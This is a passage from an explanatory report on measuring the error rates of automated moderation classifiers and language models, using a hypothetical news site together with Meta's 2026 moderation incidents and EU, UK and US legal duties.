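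One way to make verdicts more consistent is to run the model many times and take a majority vote. Patel and colleagues did this with 30 runs at a temperature of 0.6, which costs thirty times as much as a single run. But voting doesn't correct an error the model makes in most runs. If a model wrongly flags a permitted comment in 70% of runs, a majority of 30 runs will flag it about 98% of the time.

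Setting the temperature to zero is cheaper and removes most of the variation, though a hosted model may still give slightly different results between requests. It doesn't prevent results from changing when the vendor replaces the model. Fasching and Lelkes used a version of OpenAI's moderation service called "omni-moderation-latest", a name that doesn't identify a fixed model. Researchers who repeated the *HateBench* study in 2026 could not tell whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the earlier experiments.

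### Stated reasons

A conventional classifier returns a number, while a language model can also give a reason, such as that a comment "insults another reader". This is useful to a site that has to answer complaints, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict.

In the antisemitism study, the models' explanations became less informative as the prompts became more elaborate. With simple prompts, each model's explanations for posts it labeled antisemitic differed significantly in meaning from its explanations for other posts, but for most models this difference was not significant with step-by-step prompts. Hasan and colleagues add that automated measures have trouble detecting invented reasoning that sounds plausible.

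A site can trace a verdict more reliably if the model answers separate questions and a fixed formula turns the answers into the verdict. A moderator can see, for example, that a comment passed because the model answered "no" to the question about targeting a group. That answer can still be wrong, and Paschalides and colleagues advise against using such answers as verified reasons for sanctions or as a replacement for human review.

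To check the model's reasons, the editors can have a moderator read a hundred of them and note whether the cited clause exists, whether the quoted words are in the comment, and whether the model has identified the right target. The editors can also change the fact that a reason depends on and see whether the verdict changes. For example, the rule allows "Only an idiot would close that library, and the mayor just did" but forbids "Only an idiot would write that column, and Helen just did", because Helen is on the staff. If the model allows the first comment "because the target is a politician" and also allows the second, the target probably did not determine the verdict.

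### Letting a language model mark the test

Labelling 4,000 comments by hand is tedious, and a language model could do it within the hour. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is safe for hate speech. The language models' labels differed from people's on individual texts, but they ranked other classifiers in a similar order to human labels. The researchers conclude that language models might help to compare systems but are not a substitute for human annotators.

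An editor could therefore use machine labels to narrow ten candidates down to three. But the editor needs accurate individual labels to estimate how many permitted comments a candidate would remove. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label the original *HateBench* texts, which people had already labelled. It matched the human labels 86.4% of the time. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful, about 18% of the harmless texts, but only 270 hateful texts harmless. Its performance also varied widely by group, with an F1 score of 0.96 for texts about Christians, about 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. The texts were machine-written, so the rates may differ for readers' comments.

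If the news site used a model with these tendencies to mark the test, it would count many wrongful removals as correct. The problem gets worse if the tested model is similar to the marking model, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes, which the test would then miss.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard, so it helps to know how divided people are about a comment. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares language models with people on 70 comments, each labelled by more than 200 people. With that many labels per comment, a tester can tell whether a model's label differs from nearly everyone's or matches those of, say, 40% of people.

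### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta is making this change on a large scale. In March 2026 it announced it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. For some kinds of violation, Meta's goal is at least 90% by the end of the year.

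Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's claim that its automated moderation systems "on average" make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Meta employees had told *The Guardian* that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and Meta attributed several wrongful takedowns that autumn to automation.

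Comparing the software with the reviewers it replaces is the right approach. But the meaning of the 13% depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers handle posts that include 1,000 violations. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 permitted posts. A language model that finds 10% more violations catches 770. Its wrongful removals could then be any of these:

| If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to | Wrongful removals by reviewers | Wrongful removals by the model |
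|---|---|---|
| The number of wrongful removals | 100 | 87 |
| The share of removals that are wrongful | 100 | 94 |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations together | 100 | 118 |

In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes overall than people did but removes more permitted speech. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which doesn't make clear which row applies.

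Wrongful removals can fall by 13% on average and still rise for speakers of some languages. If the reviewers wrongly removed 80 posts in English and 20 in other languages, a model that wrongly removed 57 and 30 would make 13% fewer wrongful removals overall, but speakers of the other languages would wrongly lose 50% more posts.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. This is a share of all content, most of which nobody would think of removing, so it can be low even when a large share of removals are wrongful. On the news site, 0.1% would be 100 comments a day. At the higher of the two thresholds discussed earlier, the site removed about 300 comments a day, so a third of its removals would be wrongful.

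For outsiders to judge the 13% and the 10%, Meta would have to publish:

- **The sample.** A random sample of all posts, a sample of posts that users reported and a set of hard cases would give very different error rates.
- **The prevalence of violations in the sample.** Without it, nobody can work out what precision would be on the platform.
- **The reference labels.** Readers need to know who decided which verdicts were mistakes, under which version of the rules, and how often those people agreed. In March, Meta described comparing its AI with its "most experienced reviewers", while the later statement mentions only "humans".
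- **Wrongful removals and missed violations, separately,** for each rule, language and group, with confidence intervals.

Reference labels can change with how reviewers are trained and organised. Meta's estimate of the share of content viewed on Instagram that contained nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and the company attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and organisation. If such changes can raise an estimate by about half, they can also shift a comparison between people and software by more than 13%. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. Unless people check a random sample of the AI's labels, the measurements may miss the same violations as the enforcement systems.

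Meta's March announcement gives results for some kinds of content, such as sexual solicitation by adults, where it says the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It gives no such figures for harassment or hate speech, where context matters more. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to the new system and has called for independent oversight and more transparent data. The Board's access may help Meta improve, but people whose posts are removed cannot check the figures until someone publishes them.

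### A test for the news site

The site can do for itself what Meta has not done in public. The editors already have 4,000 comments that moderators labelled under the site's rule, and they can test a language model on the same ones:

1. Choose a dated version of the model, set the temperature to zero, and record both. If the vendor offers only a "latest" version, expect to repeat the test often.
2. Write the prompt using other comments, then stop changing it. A prompt adjusted until it does well on the test sample will look better than it is.
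3. Write two paraphrases of the rule, and have moderators confirm that they would reach the same verdicts with all three wordings.
4. Run each wording five times on every comment, with the same thread and account history that the moderators saw.
5. For each wording, estimate precision, recall and the false positive rate, overall and by group. Count refusals and unclear answers separately.

That makes 60,000 requests, which would cost about $7 with Luna or $71 with Sol at the prices for short texts, and several times more with full threads. The editors should keep the weights from the original sample, although these make the estimate for the lowest score band imprecise. Moderators can improve that estimate by reading a few hundred of the comments that the language model flags on ordinary days.

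The editors should then check whether the model makes the same mistakes with all three wordings. Suppose it wrongly flags about 300 permitted comments a day with each. If they are the same 300, the model has a consistent weakness, and reading the comments may reveal it. If the three sets hardly overlap, close to 900 comments a day are at risk, and the choice of synonym in the prompt determines which of them the model flags.

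Flagging a comment only when all fifteen runs agree would probably reduce wrongful removals, but it would also miss more abuse, and it would still flag an acceptable comment that all fifteen runs get wrong. This rule is in effect a new classifier, so the editors need to measure its errors on the sample too. If the model refuses or gives an unclear answer, the comment should go to a moderator, since the site's rule is to leave a comment up when its meaning is uncertain.

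## Choosing the threshold, the action and the human review

Once the editors of the invented news site have measured the classifier's errors, they have to decide what the software may do with a comment with a given score. Their decision depends on how likely the comment is to break the rule and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When removal does less harm than leaving a comment up

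Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, C_wrong the cost of removing a permitted comment and C_miss the cost of leaving a forbidden one up. Removing the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Removal is the better choice when *p* × C_miss is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, which is the same as

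p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If the editors think a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed harassing comment, *p* must exceed 0.8 to justify removal. If they think the two are equally bad, it must exceed 0.5. For explicit threats, they might think a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, and *p* would then only have to exceed 0.2.

No test can supply these costs, because they are value judgements. But a site that deletes comments has already made such a judgement, whether or not anyone wrote it down. At the lower of the two thresholds discussed earlier, the software would remove 400 harassing comments and 1,990 permitted ones a day. That makes sense only if a missed harassing comment is about five times as bad as a wrongful removal. The editors can compare their options by adding up the daily costs, counting each missed harassing comment as 1:

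| | Wrongful removals | Missed abuse | Total if equally bad | Total if wrongful removal is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at the lower threshold | 1,990 | 100 | 2,090 | 8,060 |
| Delete at the higher threshold | 100 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The higher threshold is best if wrongly deleting a post is as bad as leaving harassment up. If it is four times as bad, the site would do better to delete nothing automatically.

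The rule applies to each comment, so average precision can mislead. If half of the flagged comments each have a 98% chance of being harassing and the other half each have a 62% chance, overall precision is 80%, but the site should remove only the first half.

### What a score of 0.9 means on a real site

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score is often not one. Suppose a developer tested the classifier on equal numbers of harassing and permitted comments, and 90% of the comments scored 0.9 were harassing, or nine for every permitted one. On the news site, permitted comments outnumber harassing ones by 199 to 1. If only the prevalence differs, there will be 199 permitted comments with that score for every nine harassing ones, so *p* is 9 / (9 + 199), or about 4%.

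In general, if *s* is a score that was correct on a half-and-half test set and π is the prevalence on the site,

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)].

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Score | Probability on the half-and-half set | Probability on the news site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 83% |

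A comment here would need a score of nearly 0.999 to have a 0.8 probability of breaking the rules. TSPA's example threshold for automatic removal is 0.99, but the rules would permit two-thirds of the comments with exactly that score.

Perspective's users had this problem because Jigsaw had normalised its scores to a balanced set. Hartmann and colleagues add that a score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters, and that researchers often chose a threshold for each study without reporting it. If the library comment's score of 0.86 had been correct on a balanced set, the comment would have about a 3% chance of breaking a rule on a site like this one.

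Even the 3% assumes that the site's rule matches the one behind the test labels, and the site allows insults to politicians. The editors can avoid this assumption by calibrating the scores on their own comments. They already have 500 labelled comments from above the 0.8 threshold, and they can sort these by score. Suppose that the higher threshold is 0.97:

| Score | Labelled | Found harassing | Estimated probability | Comments a day |
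|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 20 | 7% | 1,435 |
| 0.9 to 0.97 | 137 | 22 | 16% | 655 |
| Above 0.97 | 63 | 42 | 67% | 300 |

The 95% interval for the top band runs from 54% to 77%, so even its upper end is below 80%. The probability may be high enough for deletion in a narrower band, perhaps above 0.995. Moderators could check this by labelling every comment above 0.97 for three days, or about 900 comments.

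The same score can also mean different things for different groups. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 6% of permitted comments in a minority dialect. If harassment is as common in the dialect as elsewhere and the classifier catches 80% of it, only about 6% of the flags on dialect comments are correct, compared with 17% overall. A threshold that minimises the total harm from errors across the site could therefore put much of that harm on one group of readers. The editors should check the calibration for each group they can identify. If they cannot correct it for a group, they should choose an action that does less harm when a flag is wrong.

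### Comparing the possible actions

The removal rule works for any action if the editors replace the two costs with the harm the action does to a permitted comment and the good it does when the comment really is harassing:

probability needed = harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + good if right).

The figures in this table are invented, and again count one missed harassing comment as 1:

| Action | Can the site undo a mistake? | Harm if wrong | Good if right | Probability needed |
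|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent account ban | Only if an appeal succeeds, and the author has lost readers meanwhile | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| Removal | It can restore the text, but the discussion has moved on | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Reduced visibility | Yes, but the author seldom knows to complain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Hold until a moderator reads it | Yes, usually the same day | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Warning to the author | The author can post the comment anyway | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
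| Triage, with the comment left up | There is nothing to undo | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |

Reducing a comment's visibility requires almost as much certainty as removing it, even though it looks milder, because it can go on unnoticed. An author whose comment sinks to the bottom of the page will probably assume that nobody liked it, but could complain if it disappeared.

A warning helps only if authors act on it. The 0.4 in the table is a generous estimate, based on Jigsaw's report that 40% of users changed their comment after a warning and on the assumption that every change removed the abuse. Warnings do more harm if the same people keep getting them. Someone who is warned every week because of their dialect might stop commenting.

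With these figures, the news site would hold comments that score above 0.97. For comments that score from 0.9 to 0.97, it would warn the author and have a moderator read the comment after publication. It would only triage comments that score from 0.8 to 0.9. It would not delete anything automatically.

The 80% threshold for removal also assumes that the only alternative is to leave the comment up. If a moderator is available, the software could instead hold the comment for review, which takes it off the page just as quickly. Counting the moderator's time as 0.02, as in the triage row, the expected loss is 0.02 + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) for a hold and 4 × (1 − *p*) for deletion. Deletion is then better only if *p* exceeds about 99.4%, assuming the moderator decides correctly and soon. Saving half a minute of work is therefore a weak reason to delete a comment unread.

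Bans are especially risky when they are based on a count of automated flags. Suppose every flag gives the author a strike, strikes expire after a year, as Meta's do, and three strikes lead to a ban. A reader who posts one permitted comment a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a 98% chance of getting at least three strikes within a year. If the chance of a wrong flag is 0.1%, the chance of getting three strikes is still about 0.6%, or about 60 people on a site with 10,000 such readers. A site that bans repeat offenders should therefore count only violations that a moderator has confirmed.

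### What it costs to read the flags

At ten seconds each, the news site's 2,390 daily flags would take a moderator less than seven hours. But opening the thread and checking whether an account has been pursuing someone takes longer. If that takes 30 seconds per flag, the review would take about 20 hours, or two and a half shifts, and would cost about 400 dollars a day if moderators earn 20 dollars an hour. Reviewing only the 300 comments that score above 0.97 would take two and a half hours at the same pace.

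TSPA notes that platforms may set thresholds by how much their reviewers can handle. If the site held all 2,390 comments each day and its two moderators could read 1,920, the backlog would grow by 470 a day. After a week, 3,290 comments would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 1.7 days. By then few people are still reading the thread, so holding a comment is close to removing it, and removal needs a much higher probability.

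*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models this problem with software that makes a provisional decision on each new post, decides whether to add the post to a queue for human review, and chooses which post a reviewer should read next. If the news site's moderators always read the highest-scoring comments first, they find the most abuse per hour, but lower-scoring held comments, which are more likely to be permitted, stay in the queue longest. The editors could set a limit of a few hours, after which the software publishes any held comment that nobody has read, except for apparent threats.

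### Whether moderators follow the score

Human review prevents wrongful removals only if moderators overrule wrong flags. A moderator with 960 flags to read in a shift may find it easier to agree with the software. If moderators agreed with 30% of the wrong flags, the site would still remove about 600 permitted comments a day, each with a moderator's approval.

A note beside a text can change how people judge it. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, for example, crowd workers were more lenient when they knew a tweet's dialect. A toxicity score is a different kind of note and might push moderators towards removal instead. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderators' biases, cites research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement, and other work that found new kinds of bias when people moderate with AI. These findings make it plausible that moderators would defer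 to a score, but an editor cannot use them to estimate how often the site's own moderators would approve a wrong flag.

The site can measure how showing the score affects moderators' decisions with a small experiment. Experienced moderators choose 400 comments that they agree the rules allow. The software mixes these into the normal queue and shows a high score beside a random half of them. If moderators remove 12% of the comments with a score and 5% of those without, showing the score has raised the wrongful removal rate by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 12. At 1,990 wrong flags a day, those rates would mean about 240 wrongful removals with the score shown and 100 without it.

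Five out of six flags in this queue are wrong, so moderators may also get used to approving comments and miss real harassment. The experiment should therefore include some comments that clearly break the rule.

If the score sways moderators, the simplest remedy is to use it to order the queue but not display it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes another remedy, letting moderators decide in advance when to trust the model. For example, they might trust it on explicit threats but not on comments that quote someone else.

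Some errors come from human review rather than from the classifier's score. *Venire* (2024) reports that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates", and that one person usually makes each decision because resources are limited. Its system learns from moderation logs which cases moderators are likely to disagree on, and sends those to a panel. The news site could do something similar by asking for a second opinion only when a moderator wants to remove a comment but is unsure.

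### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

An appeal lets someone whose comment was removed ask for another decision. People choose whether to appeal, so appeals are not a random sample of removals. A low rate of successful appeals therefore doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes, though platforms sometimes cite it as evidence of this.

Suppose that the news site ignored the advice above and deleted everything over the higher threshold, 300 comments a day, of which 100 were permitted. The error rate among removals is 33% in every row of this table:

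| Who appeals, and who decides | Appeals over permitted comments | Appeals over harassing comments | Removals reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wrongly removed authors and 2% of the others; a careful moderator decides | 10 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 5% of wrongly removed authors and 20% of the others; a careful moderator decides | 5 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| The same people as in the first row; the same classifier decides | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

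A reversal rate of zero could mean that the site makes no mistakes or that it doesn't correct them. To measure the error rate, moderators should reread a random sample of removed comments, including those whose authors did not complain.

Even in the first row, appeals correct only 10 of the 100 wrongful removals. Some people never learn that their comment is gone, and others decide that a few lines about a library are not worth appealing over. People who lose an account have more reason to appeal, but not all of them do. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that a human reviewer judged to support a Romanian fascist organisation, mainly because of its profile picture. The user did not appeal, and the Board is examining the ban only because Meta referred it. Without an appeal, the ban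 would not have counted in a reversal rate, whether it was right or wrong.

TSPA says that platforms usually automate appeals and quality checks less than other decisions, because these catch mistakes made elsewhere. As an example of how far an automated mistake can spread, it cites a bug in March 2021 that led Twitter to suspend users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". An appeal system that relied on the same faulty rule would presumably have rejected every appeal. TSPA also warns that people can flood an appeals process to obstruct it, so a site may need to limit how many appeals one account can make.

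At the news site, reviewing fourteen appeals a day at five minutes each would take a human moderator 70 minutes. The moderator should be someone who did not make the first decision, and the commenter should be able to explain what the comment meant.

### Account bans and automated appeals at Meta

Meta's use of automation in 2026 shows the risk of weak human review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in March it would give AI a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals. Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work.

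Constantin summarises several cases from *The New York Times*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later the company refused and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. The software may have correctly detected what the hackers did with the accounts and still penalised the wrong person. Nothing she tried worked until the newspaper intervened.

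More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta said its new tools make fewer mistakes than people, a comparison with the weaknesses described in the previous section. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If that is true, the five cases are not evidence against the new language models, but they are still evidence about appeals, because an effective appeal should catch a mistake whichever tool made it.

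Similar complaints came from Germany. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes a journalist in Berlin, Fran Soza Martínez, who lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the link to object, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not submitted any. The founder of an arts platform in Hamburg paid for a subscription that promises human support, but she reached a person only once, and that person could not help. Meta had said in March that people would keep a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a human was guaranteed to review each appeal.

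Nobody can calculate an error rate from these individual stories. McConnell, an Oversight Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons. Thousands of wrongful bans could be a tiny share of that total and still be a serious problem for the people affected.

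### The Oversight Board's decision in June

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) was its first decision on a permanent ban. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but had concerns about due process (fair procedures for the people a decision affects).

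The case began with threats that Meta did not review promptly. Meta acted on them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Most targets of harassment do not know anyone at Meta, so a fair process has to let people challenge decisions to leave abuse up as well as decisions to take content down. On the news site, a report from Helen could move a comment to the front of the queue, whatever its score, instead of triggering automatic deletion.

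The Board also found that the gap between Meta's penalties on Instagram was too large. Before permanently banning an account, Meta only restricted it from broadcasting live, which many people never do. Meta had restricted this account in that way ten times. The Board suggested temporarily stopping such users from posting, which would match the penalty to the violation and be easier to undo.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, largely from users who did not understand their bans or thought them wrong. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called this evidence anecdotal, but set out the general principle that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and human review to have priority in borderline cases.

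A second automated check will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes unless it has new information, such as the author's explanation or evidence that somebody hacked the account. The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, but its list leaves out how many people appeal and how many succeed. Outsiders would need those figures and a reviewed random sample of bans to judge whether appeals correct mistakes.

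### No Kings and Lula

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, an American protest movement against President Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators could not access it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, but gave a different explanation the next day.

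According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta said a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate. An automated security system mistook this for bot traffic. Meta apologised and said an automated review had found the mistake about an hour later.

According to this description, the failure was in network security, not in a harassment classifier. The security system reacted to how fast the account was reading, so better training data about abuse would not have helped. A different action, limiting the tool's requests, would presumably have stopped the traffic without taking the coalition's posts offline. Mistakenly taking posts offline for 90 minutes also does more harm at the height of a protest than on an ordinary night.

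In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and the dispute reached the electoral court in October. The clearest wrongful restriction was on 23 September, when Meta disabled the campaign's advertising account for just over an hour. *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições* (Abrão, 2026) reports the company's explanation that software looking for fraudulent advertisements mistook a legitimate one for an advertisement posing as a government social programme. According to Meta, the system then mistakenly treated earlier restrictions on the account as serious violations and blocked it. Meta reversed the decision after an appeal.

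The fraud classifier and the software that imposed a penalty based on past restrictions both failed here. If only the classifier had failed, the campaign might have lost only one advertisement. Meta had run the search under an agreement with the Brazilian attorney general's office, and it said the agreement included an acknowledgement that stricter filters might catch legitimate advertisements.

According to Meta, other complaints involved no moderation decision. Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula* reports that the company blamed a fault in counting Instagram video views, which affected users in more than 100 countries but did not reduce the videos' reach. Savarese (2026), in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, adds that a separate fault disrupted the creation of some advertisements for a day.

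Meta denied any political bias, but Wallace cites a *Folha de S. Paulo* newspaper report that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which weakened the technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. To settle whether Meta was biased, outsiders would need to know how often the same systems restricted comparable accounts on each side, because a handful of incidents is not enough.

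In a statement on 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error. They asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts human review before Meta acts against them. They also thought that a team of expert reviewers should have handled the restriction on Lula's advertising account.

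*Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta began requiring a person to check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is a sensible safeguard where a mistake could affect an election, but it covered only accounts that were already prominent. It would not have covered Soza Martínez's podcast or most people whose posts or accounts an automated system removes by mistake.

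## Legal duties, published error rates and re-testing after launch

The two-hour check that Meta introduced in Brazil protected only the presidential campaigns. Other people whose posts disappear depend on the legal duties of every site or platform. These duties differ greatly between the European Union, Britain and the United States, but none of the three sets a maximum error rate for software that detects harassment.

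### The European Union

The main law in the EU is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its duties grow with the size and type of the service:

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Describe moderation tools in the terms of service, and enforce the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights |
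| 15 | The same, except micro and small firms | Report at least once a year on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| 17 | All services that host users' content | Give users reasons for a restriction, including whether software detected the content or took the decision |
| 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions, which software may not take alone |
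| 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks at least once a year, including risks to freedom of expression, and reduce them |

Under Article 17, the person who wrote the library comment would learn that software had removed it and which rule it supposedly broke. They might still have no right to the complaints process in Article 20, which covers only online platforms. A site that hosts users' comments only as an ancillary feature of its main service does not count as an online platform, and the European Parliament and Council give the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example.

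Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) may come closest to requiring a test. It doesn't mention testing, but it requires operators to enforce their rules "diligently", and an operator who deletes comments with an untested classifier arguably doesn't. Article 35 does mention testing, but only as one of several measures that the largest platforms can take to reduce the risks they find. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), those platforms will probably also need a data protection impact assessment once they identify such a risk.

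Article 15 of the Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*), but the Act doesn't define either term. When Wei and colleagues tried to report recall for part of Reddit as the Act might require, they found several defensible ways to do it and called for legal clarification.

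### Britain

The *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts services on which users can do little more than comment on the provider's own content. *Scope of the Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows, gives newspaper comment sections as an example, so the invented news site would probably be exempt. It could lose the exemption if it let readers send each other private messages.

On services that the Act does cover, users can complain when "proactive technology" removes their post or makes it less visible. This technology includes software that looks for forbidden content before anyone reports it. Under the part of the Act titled *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, users can complain only if they think the service used the technology in a way its terms don't provide for. For example, if the terms limit the software to acting on threats, a user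 could complain when it removes a rude remark.

Ofcom, the regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend how services can meet their duties. Before recommending proactive technology in a code, it must consider how accurate, effective and unbiased the technology is. Before ordering a particular service to use such technology, it must also consider how common the content is and how far the technology might interfere with lawful expression.

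In 2025 Ofcom proposed criteria for services to apply when they choose and configure this technology. It asked for an "appropriate balance between precision and recall", and for people to review an "appropriate proportion" of what the software detects. To find the balance, a service would consider the risk of harm, how common the content is, the share of detections that are wrong and how well its later checks catch mistakes. In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith objects that the draft gave no numbers for any of this. He adds that the later checks could apparently be automated too, and that users could not predict what would happen to their posts.

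If the criteria covered harassment, the news site's operator could consider every listed factor and call the balance at either of its two thresholds appropriate, although the lower one would wrongly flag 1,990 comments a day and the higher one about 100. Ofcom acknowledged that its flexibility could lead to "significant variation in impact on users' freedom of expression between services".

A single numerical limit would also cause problems, because the precision a site needs depends on what it does with flagged content and how harmful that content is. Smith accepts that Ofcom is in a difficult position, since it also has to avoid dictating the technology. But a regulator could let each service choose its own balance between precision and recall and still require it to publish both figures, with a description of the sample.

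The final version is much narrower than the draft, which also covered fraud, grooming and the encouragement of suicide. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology to detect images of child sexual abuse that nobody has previously identified. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on a broader range of harms. Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) explains that Parliament has 40 days to object to the new code, which takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The code therefore cannot be in force before January 2027.

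Ofcom has also advised the government on minimum accuracy standards, but only for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom favoured accreditation based on audits, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The sample application form in Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* includes questions for developers about which harms their technology can detect, what data it can process and what it outputs. An accredited tool could still perform differently on a particular service.

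In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports that supporters of the Act find its enforcement too slow and cautious, while critics complain that over-removal is built into the Act. Better public reporting of error rates would help show whether the critics are right.

### The United States

American law leaves private sites much freer. The First Amendment restricts governments, and it also protects a newspaper's choice of which comments to publish. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields sites from liability when they act in good faith to restrict material they consider harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. No general federal law requires a site to test its classifier, publish error rates or hear appeals. Some states have passed reporting laws, and companies have challenged several of them in court. The First Amendment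 would, however, restrict a city that ran a classifier on comments on its own official page.

### One day of removals and five published figures

A company that has to report an error rate can choose from several. Suppose the news site deletes the 300 comments a day above its higher threshold. The rules permit 100 of those comments, and appeals restore 10 of them. The software also leaves up 300 of the day's 500 harassing comments. The site could truthfully publish any of these figures:

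| Published figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts among all comments | 99,600 / 100,000 | 99.6% |
| Wrongful removals among all comments | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 10 / 300 | 3.3% |
| Wrongful removals among all removals | 100 / 300 | 33% |
| Harassing comments left up | 300 / 500 | 60% |

The appeals figure is the easiest to produce because the site can take it from its records without rereading anything, but it is a tenth of the true error rate among removals. Moderators have to label random samples to calculate the other four figures.

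Meta's figure of less than 0.1% for Facebook and Instagram is of the second kind, and it combines both platforms and all their languages.

Twitter's last transparency report before Elon Musk bought the company covered the second half of 2021. Tonneau and colleagues note that it presented hate speech as one of the categories the company acted on most. Yet in their own audit, about 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months. These findings are compatible because outsiders can't work out from a count of actions what share of hateful content a company missed. Tonneau and colleagues also cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

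A company-wide figure can also hide failures in particular languages. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act therefore requires the largest platforms to report their accuracy indicators separately for each official language of the member states. The requirement does not cover Arabic, one of the two languages in which the classifiers in the Twitter audit were worst at ranking hate.

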